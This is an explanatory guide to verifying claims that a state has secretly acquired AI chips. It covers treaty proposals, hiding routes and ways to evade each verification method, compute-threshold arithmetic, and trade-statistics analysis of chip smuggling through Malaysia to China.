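# How to Verify Claims That a State Has Secretly Acquired AI Compute

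## What covert AI compute is and who would have to detect it

AI compute is the specialized chips, and the servers that hold them, used to train and run artificial intelligence models. Covert AI compute is the part that a state holds or controls and hides from those entitled to know about it. Several research groups have proposed international agreements to limit AI development, and most of these proposals work by controlling the hardware. Such an agreement would achieve little if one party could keep a secret stock, so a monitor has to judge whether any party has done so. The monitor might be an international inspectorate, a rival government or an independent research group.

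### Chips, data centers and H100-equivalents

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once, which is most of what an AI model needs. The best-known AI chips are made by the American company Nvidia. Several chips go into a server, and servers are stacked in racks. A data center is a building that houses the racks and supplies them with electricity, cooling and fast network links. Training a leading model means adjusting its billions of internal numbers until it performs well, which takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Running one copy of the finished model takes far fewer chips.

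Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a data-center chip from 2022, and a chip that calculates twice as fast counts as two. The unit is crude, since it usually compares peak speed and leaves out memory and networking, but it gives a sense of scale. Ten thousand H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of ways to enforce AI agreements.

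The number of chips matters because it determines how fast a state could break a limit on training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second. At half that speed in training, 16 H100s would take about four years to reach 10^24 operations, and 10,000 would take a little over two days.

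### Why agreements would limit compute

AI development also needs data and algorithms, but people can copy both and store them almost anywhere. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, that compute is easier to control because it is a physical asset. Electricity is physical too, but it has too many other uses to serve as a measure of AI work.

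Chip production also depends on very few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and that only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. A monitor who could watch these companies could count new chips at the source. The total is finite, so every chip a state accounts for reduces the largest secret stock it could have.

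The weakness of this approach is that the amount of compute that matters keeps falling, so a hidden stock too small to matter when an agreement starts may soon become large enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later.

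### Routes to a hidden stock

The simplest way to obtain covert compute is to keep chips bought before the agreement and not declare them. Most existing chips would come under monitoring only if their owners declared them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that more work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Less is known about where the chips are. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house only 15 percent of the total, though it looked only for large buildings.

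Scher and colleagues argue that old chips matter even though new production will soon outnumber them, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. They do not think voluntary declarations would be enough, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. In 2025 they judged that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet.

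To secretly acquire chips sold after controls begin, a state relies on diversion, which means sending chips to a buyer or country other than the one declared. Typically, a company in a third country buys the chips and passes them on. Moving goods through a third country, called transshipment, is normal in trade and often lawful, so a cargo's route is weak evidence of diversion by itself.

A state might instead make chips in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a hidden factory for leading AI chips infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex. Undeclared output from a known factory seems more likely. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) write in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that inspectors could estimate the maximum output of such a factory from its floor area or number of lithography machines. Harack and colleagues add that money and skilled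 staff committed to known production are not available for secret production, which allows at least a rough estimate of how much a state could be making secretly.

Finally, a state could hide chips at a site it has declared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, treat a secret cluster inside a known data center as a problem separate from a secret data center. The remedy they borrow from nuclear inspection is to check a building's design, including during construction, for hidden rooms. (A state that openly declares its chips and then runs a forbidden program on them also breaks the rules, but it has no covert compute.)

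All of these chips need a building, or at least an enclosure, with power and cooling. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines one unusual option and describes the feasibility of training leading models under the sea as still unclear. Baker and colleagues observe that few companies have built underwater data centers, so a state that hired one would increase the number of people who could reveal the secret.

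### Methods and the consent they need

The verification methods a monitor can use depend largely on who has to agree to them. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues sorted ten methods on that basis and described a way to evade each one.

| Consent needed | Method | Possible evasion |
|---|---|---|
| None ("national technical means") | Satellites and other remote sensing | Build underground; release heat into a large body of water |
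| None | Whistleblowers | Keep the project small and secret |
| None | Energy monitoring | Mask the power use; build inside a power plant |
| None | Customs data | Make chips at home; use older chips |
| None | Financial intelligence | Buy through shell companies |
| The suspected state's | Data center inspections | Conceal hardware; doctor the logs |
| The suspected state's | Chip factory inspections | Conceal production capacity |
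| The suspected state's | AI developer inspections | Conceal code; use an organization not registered as a developer |
| Chip-making countries' | Location tracking built into chips | Alter the chip; fake its location |
| Chip-making countries' | Automatic reporting built into chips | Alter the chip's built-in software; spread training over many sites |

"National technical means" is an arms-control term for a state's own satellites, sensors and intercepts. Wasil and colleagues use it more broadly, for anything a government can do without the suspected state's permission, including reading customs records.

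The hardware methods are the least ready. Chips already in circulation lack them, and Harack and colleagues expect that chips with them built in would take several years to make up a meaningful part of the world's stock. Security is another obstacle. Baker and colleagues recount several cases in which individual researchers on low budgets defeated the security features of leading companies' chips. Inspections are much older, but they require an agreement, or at least an invitation. Without either, a monitor has to rely on the methods in the top half of the table.

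National intelligence agencies are better equipped as monitors than international bodies because they have had decades to build up satellites and sources. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programs, has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own efforts. They suggest that in an AI agreement, smaller countries might rely on the United States to catch violations by China, and on China to catch violations by the United States. Independent groups have only public information, though Epoch AI's count of chip owners shows that this can reveal a lot.

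### Track the chips or search for the buildings?

None of the long verification reports from 2024 and 2025 proposes basing an agreement on finding secret data centers. Scher and Thiergart argue against this most directly, in an appendix that recommends tracking chips instead, and they give three reasons.

Scher and Thiergart would monitor both chips and data centers, but they expect chip tracking to be more reliable against a determined state, for three reasons. First, data centers may be too easy to hide. Developers are learning to spread a single training run over several distant sites, so a state could split 100,000 chips into 20 clusters of 5,000. Each cluster would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and around 500 data centers worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity. Second, most data centers have nothing to do with AI, so inspecting them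 all would waste effort and intrude on sites such as those that run a government's classified networks. Third, the chip supply chain is narrow, with fewer than 20 factories to watch.

Baker and colleagues reach a similar position by breaking verification into separate tasks, such as checking declared uses of compute and ruling out undeclared clusters. They argue that a regime is about as strong as its weakest task, because a rational cheat will pick the one where detection is least likely. Suppose inspectors would catch 95 percent of violations at declared sites but only 40 percent of secret clusters. If both ways of cheating cost about the same, the cheat would build a secret cluster and face a 40 percent chance of detection. The main tools Baker and colleagues propose for detecting secret clusters are whistleblowers, staff interviews, national intelligence and a checked chain of custody,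 in which a monitor verifies the location and owner of randomly sampled chips from manufacture to destruction. They class satellite images, open sources and searches of suspect sites as supplements, because a careful state could evade each of them.

Harack and colleagues explain that the task is hard in principle because a state can show what it has, but to prove that it has no secret data center, it would have to account for everything else. Verifiers therefore start from what states declare and look for omissions in parallel. Satellites and spies are valuable in the search for omissions because they make a false declaration risky, but Harack and colleagues conclude that such unilateral methods cannot reliably verify compliance by themselves.

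Chip tracking also has a gap, because it misses chips that already existed when it began. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip came under control, a monitor would have to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement began. But that search would have to rely on less reliable methods to find the old stock. They judge this the part of verification most likely to fail as the amount of compute that matters shrinks. They estimate that a monitor can still find most facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is hiding them, but cannot rule out even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 if a state is hiding them. The 10,000 figure rests on a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

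### No treaty, and a great deal of smuggling evidence

As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement limits how much AI compute a state may have. The United States and China, whose consent any such limit would need, have talked about AI several times this year without agreeing to one. Their May talks in Beijing ended with nothing signed, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Before the two presidents met again in Washington in September, Campbell (2026) wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but narrower cooperation was possible. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit produced a channel for handling AI-related incidents but no major breakthroughs. In November the presidents agreed that humans should always take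 part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Real evidence about hidden compute therefore comes mostly from the export controls that the United States has applied to advanced AI chips since 2022. These rules require a license to send such chips to China and some other countries, which gives companies a reason to smuggle them and American officials, journalists and researchers a reason to look for smugglers. No other rule on AI hardware has produced a comparable record of concealment and detection.

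Violating an export control is different from violating an AI agreement. An export control is one country's law, and it binds sellers and resellers. If a shell company in a third country ships 5,000 restricted chips to a Chinese firm, people in that chain may have committed a crime under American law, but China has not broken an agreement, because it never agreed to the rule. Conversely, a state that had signed a limit on compute and then hid 5,000 chips it made itself would be in breach even if nobody had exported anything illegally.

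A smuggling case also concerns only a shipment and the people who arranged it, whereas a claim of covert state compute has to show that the chips exist, that the state holds or controls them, and that it has hidden them from someone entitled to know. A company may smuggle for its own profit without its government's knowledge. Governments have no duty today to report violations on their territory, but Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could address this problem by creating one, so that silence would count as a sign of complicity.

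Smuggling cases may also be a poor guide to how well a state could hide chips. A government has its own customs service and secure sites, and far more money than a trading company, so methods that catch smugglers could well miss a state program. The stakes also differ. Wasil and colleagues argue that evidence of small-scale chip smuggling would call for a milder response than evidence of an unauthorized training run.

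## Turning an accusation into a claim that can be tested

Suppose an official announces that State X has secretly acquired 100,000 AI chips. Nobody can test this accusation as a single claim, because it combines five: the chips exist, there are about 100,000 of them, they are at a specific place, the state directs the operation or at least knows of it, and possessing them breaks a rule that binds the state. Each claim needs its own evidence, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence of another.

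| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | Evidence that people may mistake for it |
|---|---|---|
| The chips exist | Serial numbers, delivery records, photographs of the hardware | A purchase order, which the seller may never have filled |
| There are this many | Counts of servers, invoices, power use | A building with room for that many |
| They are at this place | Inspections, accounts from staff | The address on a customs form |
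| The state directs the operation or knows of it | Orders, budgets, official users | The nationality of the buyer |
| The stock breaks a rule | The text of the rule, the state's declarations, dates | A breach of another country's export law |

A powerful new model from a company in State X shows that the company had a lot of computing power for some months. The model is weak evidence about what State X holds, because the company may have used chips it bought before any rule applied, or rented them lawfully abroad.

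An accusation that depends on several uncertain claims is less certain than any one of them. A monitor who is 90 percent sure of each of five claims, assuming the earlier ones are true, should be only about 59 percent sure of the whole accusation.

A testable claim specifies a minimum number of chips, a date, a place, a responsible body and the rule that was broken. For example, it might read, "On June 1, at least 50,000 H100-equivalents were at undeclared sites in State X, with the knowledge of its defense ministry, in breach of the limit on unmonitored chips." Inspectors could disprove this by finding only 5,000 chips, or by finding a declaration that State X filed in May.

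The wording of the agreement can make the monitor's job easier. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute prefer numerical limits because they prevent disputes over what a phrase means. They cite as precedent a 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Their draft also removes the need to prove intent, because the parties must assume that any AI development that exceeds the training limits without authorization is aimed at superintelligence.

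### From a smuggler to a government

Attributing a company's actions to a government requires the most care. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (2026) reports that investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. If they are right, even perfect shipping records might not show whether a Chinese ministry ordered the chips, paid for them or knew about them.

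International law also treats the state's role as a separate question. Under the articles on state responsibility that the United Nations' International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a private group's act counts as the state's if the group acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Claiming that a state knew of an act is weaker than claiming that it directed the act, but a monitor still needs evidence of that knowledge. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, brought after mines damaged British warships in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice held that control of the territory did not by itself prove that Albania knew of the mines. The court still concluded that Albania must have known, partly because Albania kept a close watch on the channel. It also allowed more use of circumstantial evidence where one state controls the territory and the other cannot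 investigate there.

The same reasoning suggests that it is easier to infer that a government knew about a large stock of chips than about a small one. A few hundred chips in a rented warehouse could escape its notice. A site with 100,000 chips would need as much electricity as a small city, and it is hard to see how anyone could arrange that supply without officials finding out.

How much a monitor must prove about the state's involvement depends on the rule. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each party promises not to conduct forbidden training or permit anyone within its jurisdiction to conduct it. A government that knowingly tolerates a private project is therefore in breach, even if it never ordered the project. The draft also requires a party that discovers a forbidden training run to halt and report it.

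A monitor can test a government's knowledge of a secret project by sharing its findings with the government and watching the response. A government that did not know can stop the project. If it protects the site instead, it can no longer claim ignorance, although its response proves little about what it knew before. Sharing the findings also warns a guilty government and gives it time to move the chips.

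### Owning chips and renting them abroad

A state or company can also rent chips over the internet from a data center in another country. For years, American export controls treated renting chips very differently from owning them. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the company keeps them outside China. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, confirmed this in guidance issued in May 2026.

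BIS said in 2009, and again in 2014, that its rules did not cover renting out computing power through the cloud. As the law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the controls therefore did not stop a data center from serving customers in other countries, even if shipping the same chips to those countries required a license.

A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrows this gap. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to prevent the use of data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that supplies "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim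 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 has 15,824 units, so the threshold is about 758 H100s.

The rule counts data centers together if they share work over a network, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting one service between two buildings. It also covers later changes of use, such as when an operator starts renting a Chinese company chips it bought for local customers. Operators that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. ABC News adds that overseas data centers serving such companies must identify their end users. If they comply, investigators will have customer records that they might previously have had to reconstruct.

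A claim needs a date because of this change. A rental contract that was lawful in 2025 may need a license in 2027, even if the chips and the customer are the same. The legality of earlier rentals is also disputed, and Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about it "contestable".

For a monitor, rented chips are usually less worrying than owned ones. The data center's owner can cut off the customer, and it has contracts, bills and logs that the host government can demand. A state that owns chips on its own territory can keep using them in a crisis and does not have to show anyone how it uses them. Rented chips can still be covert compute if a state controls them through a shell company and hides that control.

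An analyst also has to avoid counting the same chips twice. Say a Singaporean company owns 20,000 chips in Malaysia and rents them all to a Chinese developer. They belong in an estimate of the computing power that Chinese companies use, but not in an estimate of the chips in China. Anyone who adds the two estimates should subtract the chips that appear in both, which in this example would be any that had actually been moved to China.

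### How large a stock matters

No monitor can find every chip, so it has to decide how large a hidden stock its methods must detect. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem, and the International Atomic Energy Agency uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material that could be enough for a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Some weapons experts have long argued that these amounts are too high. The agency also aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of weapons-ready plutonium within about a month, because turning it into a weapon could take only weeks.

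An equivalent for compute would be the smallest stock that could complete a forbidden training run before anyone could detect and stop it. The calculation is

chips needed = operations in the run ÷ (operations per second per chip × time available in seconds)

An H100 working at half its peak speed does about 5 × 10^14 operations a second. If detection and response take 30 days, finishing a run of 10^24 operations in that time, the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, would take about 770 H100s. That is almost exactly the threshold in the new American rule, although the two have different purposes. A run of 10^26 operations would need about 77,000. For further training of an existing model, the draft lowers the limit to 10^23 operations, which about 77 H100s could reach in 30 days.

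The significant quantity therefore depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent and how fast the parties can react, and it falls as algorithms improve. The draft allows for this by letting the head of its technical body change the thresholds immediately in an emergency. The United States and China would have to approve the change for it to last more than 30 days.

Scher and colleagues set the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites high enough that ordinary people would not break it by accident, and low enough that forbidden training on an unmonitored cluster would take years. A single modern rack can exceed this limit. A monitor that finds 17 H100s has found a breach, but it would be unreasonable to expect its searches to rule out every cluster of that size in a large country.

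Even the draft's supporters expect more than that to escape tracking. A member of the team behind it has guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would go untracked, while stressing that nobody knows. He expects the number to fall as chips wear out, and thinks the hidden stock would probably be too small for a serious attempt at superintelligence. Even if he is right, 10,000 is about 13 times the number needed to complete a run of 10^24 operations in a month. If his guess is roughly correct, chip tracking alone could not show that nobody had broken the training limit, and the agreement would also have to rely on whistleblowers, intelligence and its controls on research.

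The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* measures the hidden stock as a share of the world's compute. In this scenario, which the group presents as a recommendation and not a prediction, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. In one branch, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 percent of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. The group expects such a project to progress slowly because AI research depends so heavily on compute.

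The 500,000 is an assumption for one branch, and the group's own estimates vary widely. A passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional Research for Plan A* estimates that China, if it began a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Out of 200 million chips, that would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median estimate is 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that someone detects the project later. *Introducing Plan A* reports an expectation that the parties could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, which would leave 3 million of the 200 million untraced.

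Whether a state's number of chips or its share of the world's compute matters more depends on what the other parties are doing. If they keep building and using AI, a state with 0.25 percent of the world's compute should fall behind, unless it can make up the difference with better algorithms. If they have all stopped, it has no one to fall behind, and 500,000 chips is a large amount of compute. Under a halt, a monitor should therefore set the significant quantity as a number of chips. Under an agreement like Plan A, a share of the world total makes more sense, though the number still matters for any task that becomes dangerous at a fixed amount of compute.

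### What a hidden stock should leave behind

Once a claim includes a quantity, a monitor can work out what else should be true, such as how much power the chips would need and how much they would cost. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need 6 megawatts, or 1.2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the supporting equipment. Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, or roughly $31,000 each. The table applies these figures to the bottom of the guessed range, to 100,000 chips, and to 660,000 chips, about a third above the top of the range.

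| H100s | Power | Price of chips | Sites of 5,000 | Traces to expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 12 MW | $310 million | 2 | Little to distinguish the site from an ordinary data center; purchases that a few shell companies could make |
| 100,000 | 120 MW | $3.1 billion | 20 | A major grid connection or a dedicated power plant, if the chips are together; 12,500 eight-chip servers to ship and install |
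| 660,000 | 790 MW | $21 billion | 132 | Most of the output of a large nuclear reactor; spending that is hard to hide in company accounts; a large gap in manufacturers' sales records |

These are rough figures. Smuggled chips may cost more than the list price, and the total leaves out buildings, networking and staff. The power estimate applies only to chips that are running, so a state that keeps its chips in storage would leave purchase records but would not draw the estimated power.

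The table is most useful when an expected trace is missing. If someone claims that 660,000 H100s are running at one site, and the site has no power supply anywhere near 790 megawatts, the claim is almost certainly wrong. The same check is much weaker evidence against a claim of 10,000 chips, because an ordinary connection could supply the 12 megawatts they need. A state with naval reactors might also not need the public grid. Scher and Thiergart note that American naval reactors produce between tens and the low hundreds of megawatts each.

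As chips improve, a given amount of secret compute leaves less evidence, and its power use falls faster than its cost. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that computing power per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year and computing power per dollar about 1.3-fold. At those rates, after three years, chips with the computing power of 100,000 H100s would draw about 29 megawatts instead of 120 and cost about $1.4 billion instead of $3.1 billion. An investigator who converts megawatts into chips therefore needs to state which chips the estimate assumes, because the wrong assumption could put it off by a factor of four.

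A state that spreads its chips over many small sites still has to buy the full number, and it loses some efficiency. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a government could easily afford a run split over 20 sites, even if it cost 30 percent more than a run at a single site. Splitting the chips also would not make them legal under the draft agreement, which counts separate groups as one cluster if they work together or have fast enough links.

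More sites also mean more chances of discovery. If a monitor had a 2 percent chance of finding any one site, and each discovery were independent, it would have a 33 percent chance of finding at least one of 20 sites and a 93 percent chance of finding at least one of 132. Real sites share suppliers and security practices, so the true figures could be quite different. A monitor that found one site of 5,000 chips would have confirmed only a twentieth of an accusation about 100,000 chips. It would need documents, staff or network links from that site to show that the other 19 exist.

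## Checking customs and trade statistics

Chips that a state buys abroad must cross at least one border, and the customs services on both sides normally record the crossing. These records are useful for detecting that goods have gone missing between two countries, but they rarely show exactly what the goods were or who has them now.

### National totals and single shipments

When goods enter or leave a country, a trader or broker files a customs declaration. It gives the goods' value, their origin or destination, and a product code. The code comes from the Harmonized System, an international classification, and its first six digits mean the same thing in nearly every country. Customs officers open only a small share of cargo, so the records mostly contain what traders reported.

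A statistics office adds up the declarations and publishes totals by product, month and partner country. In some countries this takes only weeks. Malaysia published its December 2025 totals on January 20, 2026 (Department of Statistics Malaysia, *Malaysia External Trade Statistics Bulletin December 2025*, 2026). Early figures may be revised, and the Department of Statistics Malaysia (2025) labeled its October 2025 data preliminary for this reason. Databases that reconcile the figures of many countries take much longer. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), published in March 2026, has data only up to 2023.

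Some countries also release individual customs declarations or ships' cargo lists, which commercial data firms collect and sell. These records often name the exporter and importer and describe the goods in words.

| | National totals | Shipment-level records |
|---|---|---|
| What they show | Value, and often weight or number of units, by product code and partner country | One consignment, with its date, description and value, and often the companies' names |
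| Who files them | Traders file declarations; a government office adds them up | Traders, brokers or shipping lines; data firms resell the records |
| Delay | Weeks for national figures; up to years for reconciled databases | Days to months, depending on the country and the data firm |
| Who publishes them | Nearly every trading country, including China, Malaysia and Taiwan | Few countries. The United States releases cargo lists for sea imports but not for air cargo; China and the European Union do not publish traders' names |
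| Main weakness | No companies, and no chip models | Missing countries, vague or false descriptions |

The lack of American air cargo data is a serious gap because AI servers are valuable enough to ship by air. Import records also don't show where goods go after they enter a country. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 to November 2025 (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*), but that figure doesn't show where the chips are today.

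Even a government may be unable to identify AI chips in its own records. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has asked the United States for the names of companies that import advanced Nvidia chips into Malaysia. He said Malaysian authorities lacked proper records of these customers and were struggling to enforce the rules without them, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

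### The gap between Malaysia's records and China's

Every export from one country should appear as an import in another. Since the 1960s, economists have compared the two records, known as mirror statistics, to look for smuggling. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz's analysis for Epoch AI, applied the method to servers. A monitor could repeat the comparison in five steps.

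1. Choose a product and a period, in this case servers in 2024 and 2025.
2. Look up the importing country's record. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia.
3. Look up the exporting country's record of the same trade. Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.
4. Subtract. About $3.2 billion of servers appear in China's statistics and not in Malaysia's.
5. Ask which side had a reason to hide the trade. An exporter in Malaysia who declares a restricted server risks trouble under American law and, since 2025, needs a Malaysian permit. The Chinese buyer has less to fear, because selling such chips is not illegal within China, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out.

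Juniewicz concludes that the data are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia. That figure is close to the result of the subtraction, but "consistent with" is the right wording because calling it smuggling requires two further assumptions. The first is that the exporters hid the missing servers because the trade was illegal. The second is that these were AI servers containing restricted chips, not ordinary servers of the kind that banks and phone companies buy.

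Converting the dollar gap into computing power adds more uncertainty. At about $31,000 per H100, $3.2 billion would buy about 103,000 chips. Newer chips offer more computing power for the money. In the largest American smuggling prosecution, over Supermicro servers, Epoch AI counts about 141,000 H100-equivalents for $2.5 billion. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

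### What else could produce the gap

Re-exports are probably the most common innocent cause of gaps between two countries' trade records. Most customs services list imports under the country where the goods were made, but exports under the last destination the exporter knows of. Suppose a factory in Malaysia builds an ordinary server and sells it to a distributor in Hong Kong, which sells it to a bank in Shanghai. Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong, and China records an import from Malaysia. Both records are accurate, but the server adds to the gap between China's recorded imports from Malaysia and Malaysia's recorded exports to China. The same convention can conceal smuggling. A server built in Taiwan that only passes through Malaysia should appear in China's statistics as Taiwanese, so comparing Malaysian and Chinese records would not reveal it.

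Free-trade zones, where goods can enter and leave duty-free, cause a similar problem. Countries differ in how they count goods in these zones, and goods in simple transit usually stay out of trade statistics. On June 5, 2026, Malaysian officers found 72 AI servers in the free-trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport. The Standard's *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth 13 mln at Kuala Lumpur airport* reports that the servers had arrived by air and were due to go to another Asian country. If they had left unnoticed, that country might have recorded an import with no matching Malaysian export.

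Product codes are a bigger difficulty, because no code isolates AI servers. Those 72 servers had been falsely declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). In October Malaysia intercepted another shipment, whose paperwork described the servers as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). If servers are declared as components on export but as servers on import, the importing country's statistics will show fewer components and more servers than the exporting country's.

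Honest traders and analysts also disagree about which customs codes to use. Nvidia classifies its AI servers under 8471.50 and its graphics cards under 8473.30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. OEC instead uses 8471.80 for servers and 8542.31 for AI chips. Code 8542.31 covers all processors and controllers, including those in cars and washing machines, and world imports under it totaled $304 billion in 2023. If exporters in Malaysia used one server code and importers in China used another, a comparison limited to either code would show a gap even if no servers were missing.

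Valuation and timing matter much less here. Import values usually include freight and insurance, which export values leave out, but adding 10 percent to Malaysia's $0.6 billion closes only $60 million of the gap. Markups could explain more, since Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. But even if every server's declared value had doubled on the way to China, Malaysia's $0.6 billion would become $1.2 billion, and $2.6 billion would still be unexplained. Goods that leave in December may arrive in January, but an average month of this trade was worth only about $160 million.

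A monitor can therefore dismiss valuation and timing as the main explanation for the discrepancy. Re-exports and mismatched codes are harder to dismiss, since either could in principle account for billions of dollars. Smuggling is probably part of the explanation too, because the seizures show that people try to smuggle servers through Malaysia, but the seizures don't show how much of the discrepancy is due to smuggling.

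### How economists test whether gaps reveal evasion

A single gap can have many causes, so economists look for a pattern across many gaps. Fisman and Wei (2004), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, compared what Hong Kong said it exported to China with what China said it imported from Hong Kong, product by product. Here the importers had the reason to lie, because they paid the taxes. For each product, the measure was

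gap = ln(exports reported by Hong Kong) − ln(imports reported by China)

where ln is the natural logarithm, so that a given percentage shortfall counts the same for a large trade as for a small one. Innocent causes such as freight costs and shipping delays should affect heavily taxed and lightly taxed goods about equally. Evasion should grow with the tax.

Fisman and Wei found that each additional percentage point of tax was associated with about 3 percent more evasion. At that rate, the ratio of reported exports to reported imports would be about a third higher for a product taxed 10 points more than another. Evasion rose sharply once the tax rate passed the median of 34 percent, according to NBER's summary of the research, *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*.

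The gap for a product was also larger when closely related products had lower taxes. This suggests that importers were misreporting goods as lower-taxed products, in addition to understating their value. A mismatch between codes can therefore be deliberate evasion or an honest mistake, so a monitor who finds one still has to ask who benefited from it.

The same two economists later studied antiques, which are a closer parallel to AI chips. Many countries restrict the export of their cultural property, but buyers in the United States can often import it openly, so exporters have a reason to hide the trade and American importers have a reason to declare it. *The Smuggling of Art, and the Art of Smuggling* (2009) compares American import records with the exporting countries' figures. More antiques were missing from the export records of more corrupt countries, and this relationship was stronger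 for countries rich in artifacts. The same test found no such pattern for toys, which exporters have no need to smuggle.

In the Malaysian gap, imports are larger than exports, as one would expect from this kind of smuggling. Tariff evasion would produce the opposite. But Fisman and Wei could compare many products, whereas a monitor looking for AI servers has only a few relevant codes and perhaps a dozen transit countries. Their results also concern averages. A strong relationship between taxes and missing imports is good evidence that evasion is common, but it does not show that evasion caused the gap for any particular product.

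The method has a more serious weakness when the suspect is a state. A gap can reveal private smuggling, but the absence of one is weak evidence that a state has complied. Half of the evidence for the Malaysian gap comes from China's customs service, which apparently recorded servers that exporters in Malaysia had not declared. A government hiding chips from a treaty partner could tell its customs service to leave them out, and then neither country's records would show a gap. Importers can also gain a reason to hide chips, as Chinese buyers of Nvidia's H20 did when China restricted imports of that model in 2025.

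### The 50 shipments that C4ADS found

Shipment-level records can identify the chips if the trader wrote down the model. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) describes how open-source investigators searched export data for two restricted Nvidia models, the A100 and the H100. They found six shipments to two Chinese companies, worth $642,060 in total. One route ran from a company in Vietnam to one in China with nearly the same name.

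In September, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit research group in Washington that investigates illicit networks, published a larger search. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. In earlier work with the New York Times, C4ADS had traced a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted chips, and that also exported similar hardware.

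The 50 shipments were worth $13.4 million in total, which is very little for this trade. The 72 servers that Malaysia seized in June 2026 were worth almost as much, at $12.9 million. At $31,000 per chip, $13.4 million would buy about 430 H100s. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, so C4ADS would have found roughly one in 1,500 of them.

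C4ADS's careful search turned up little, but that doesn't show that smuggling is rare. C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate the true volume", partly because it counted only chips that the documents explicitly mention. The true volume is surely larger. A search for H100s will miss shipments declared as "computer components" and shipments through countries whose records no data firm sells, so it mostly catches people who were careless or saw no need to hide.

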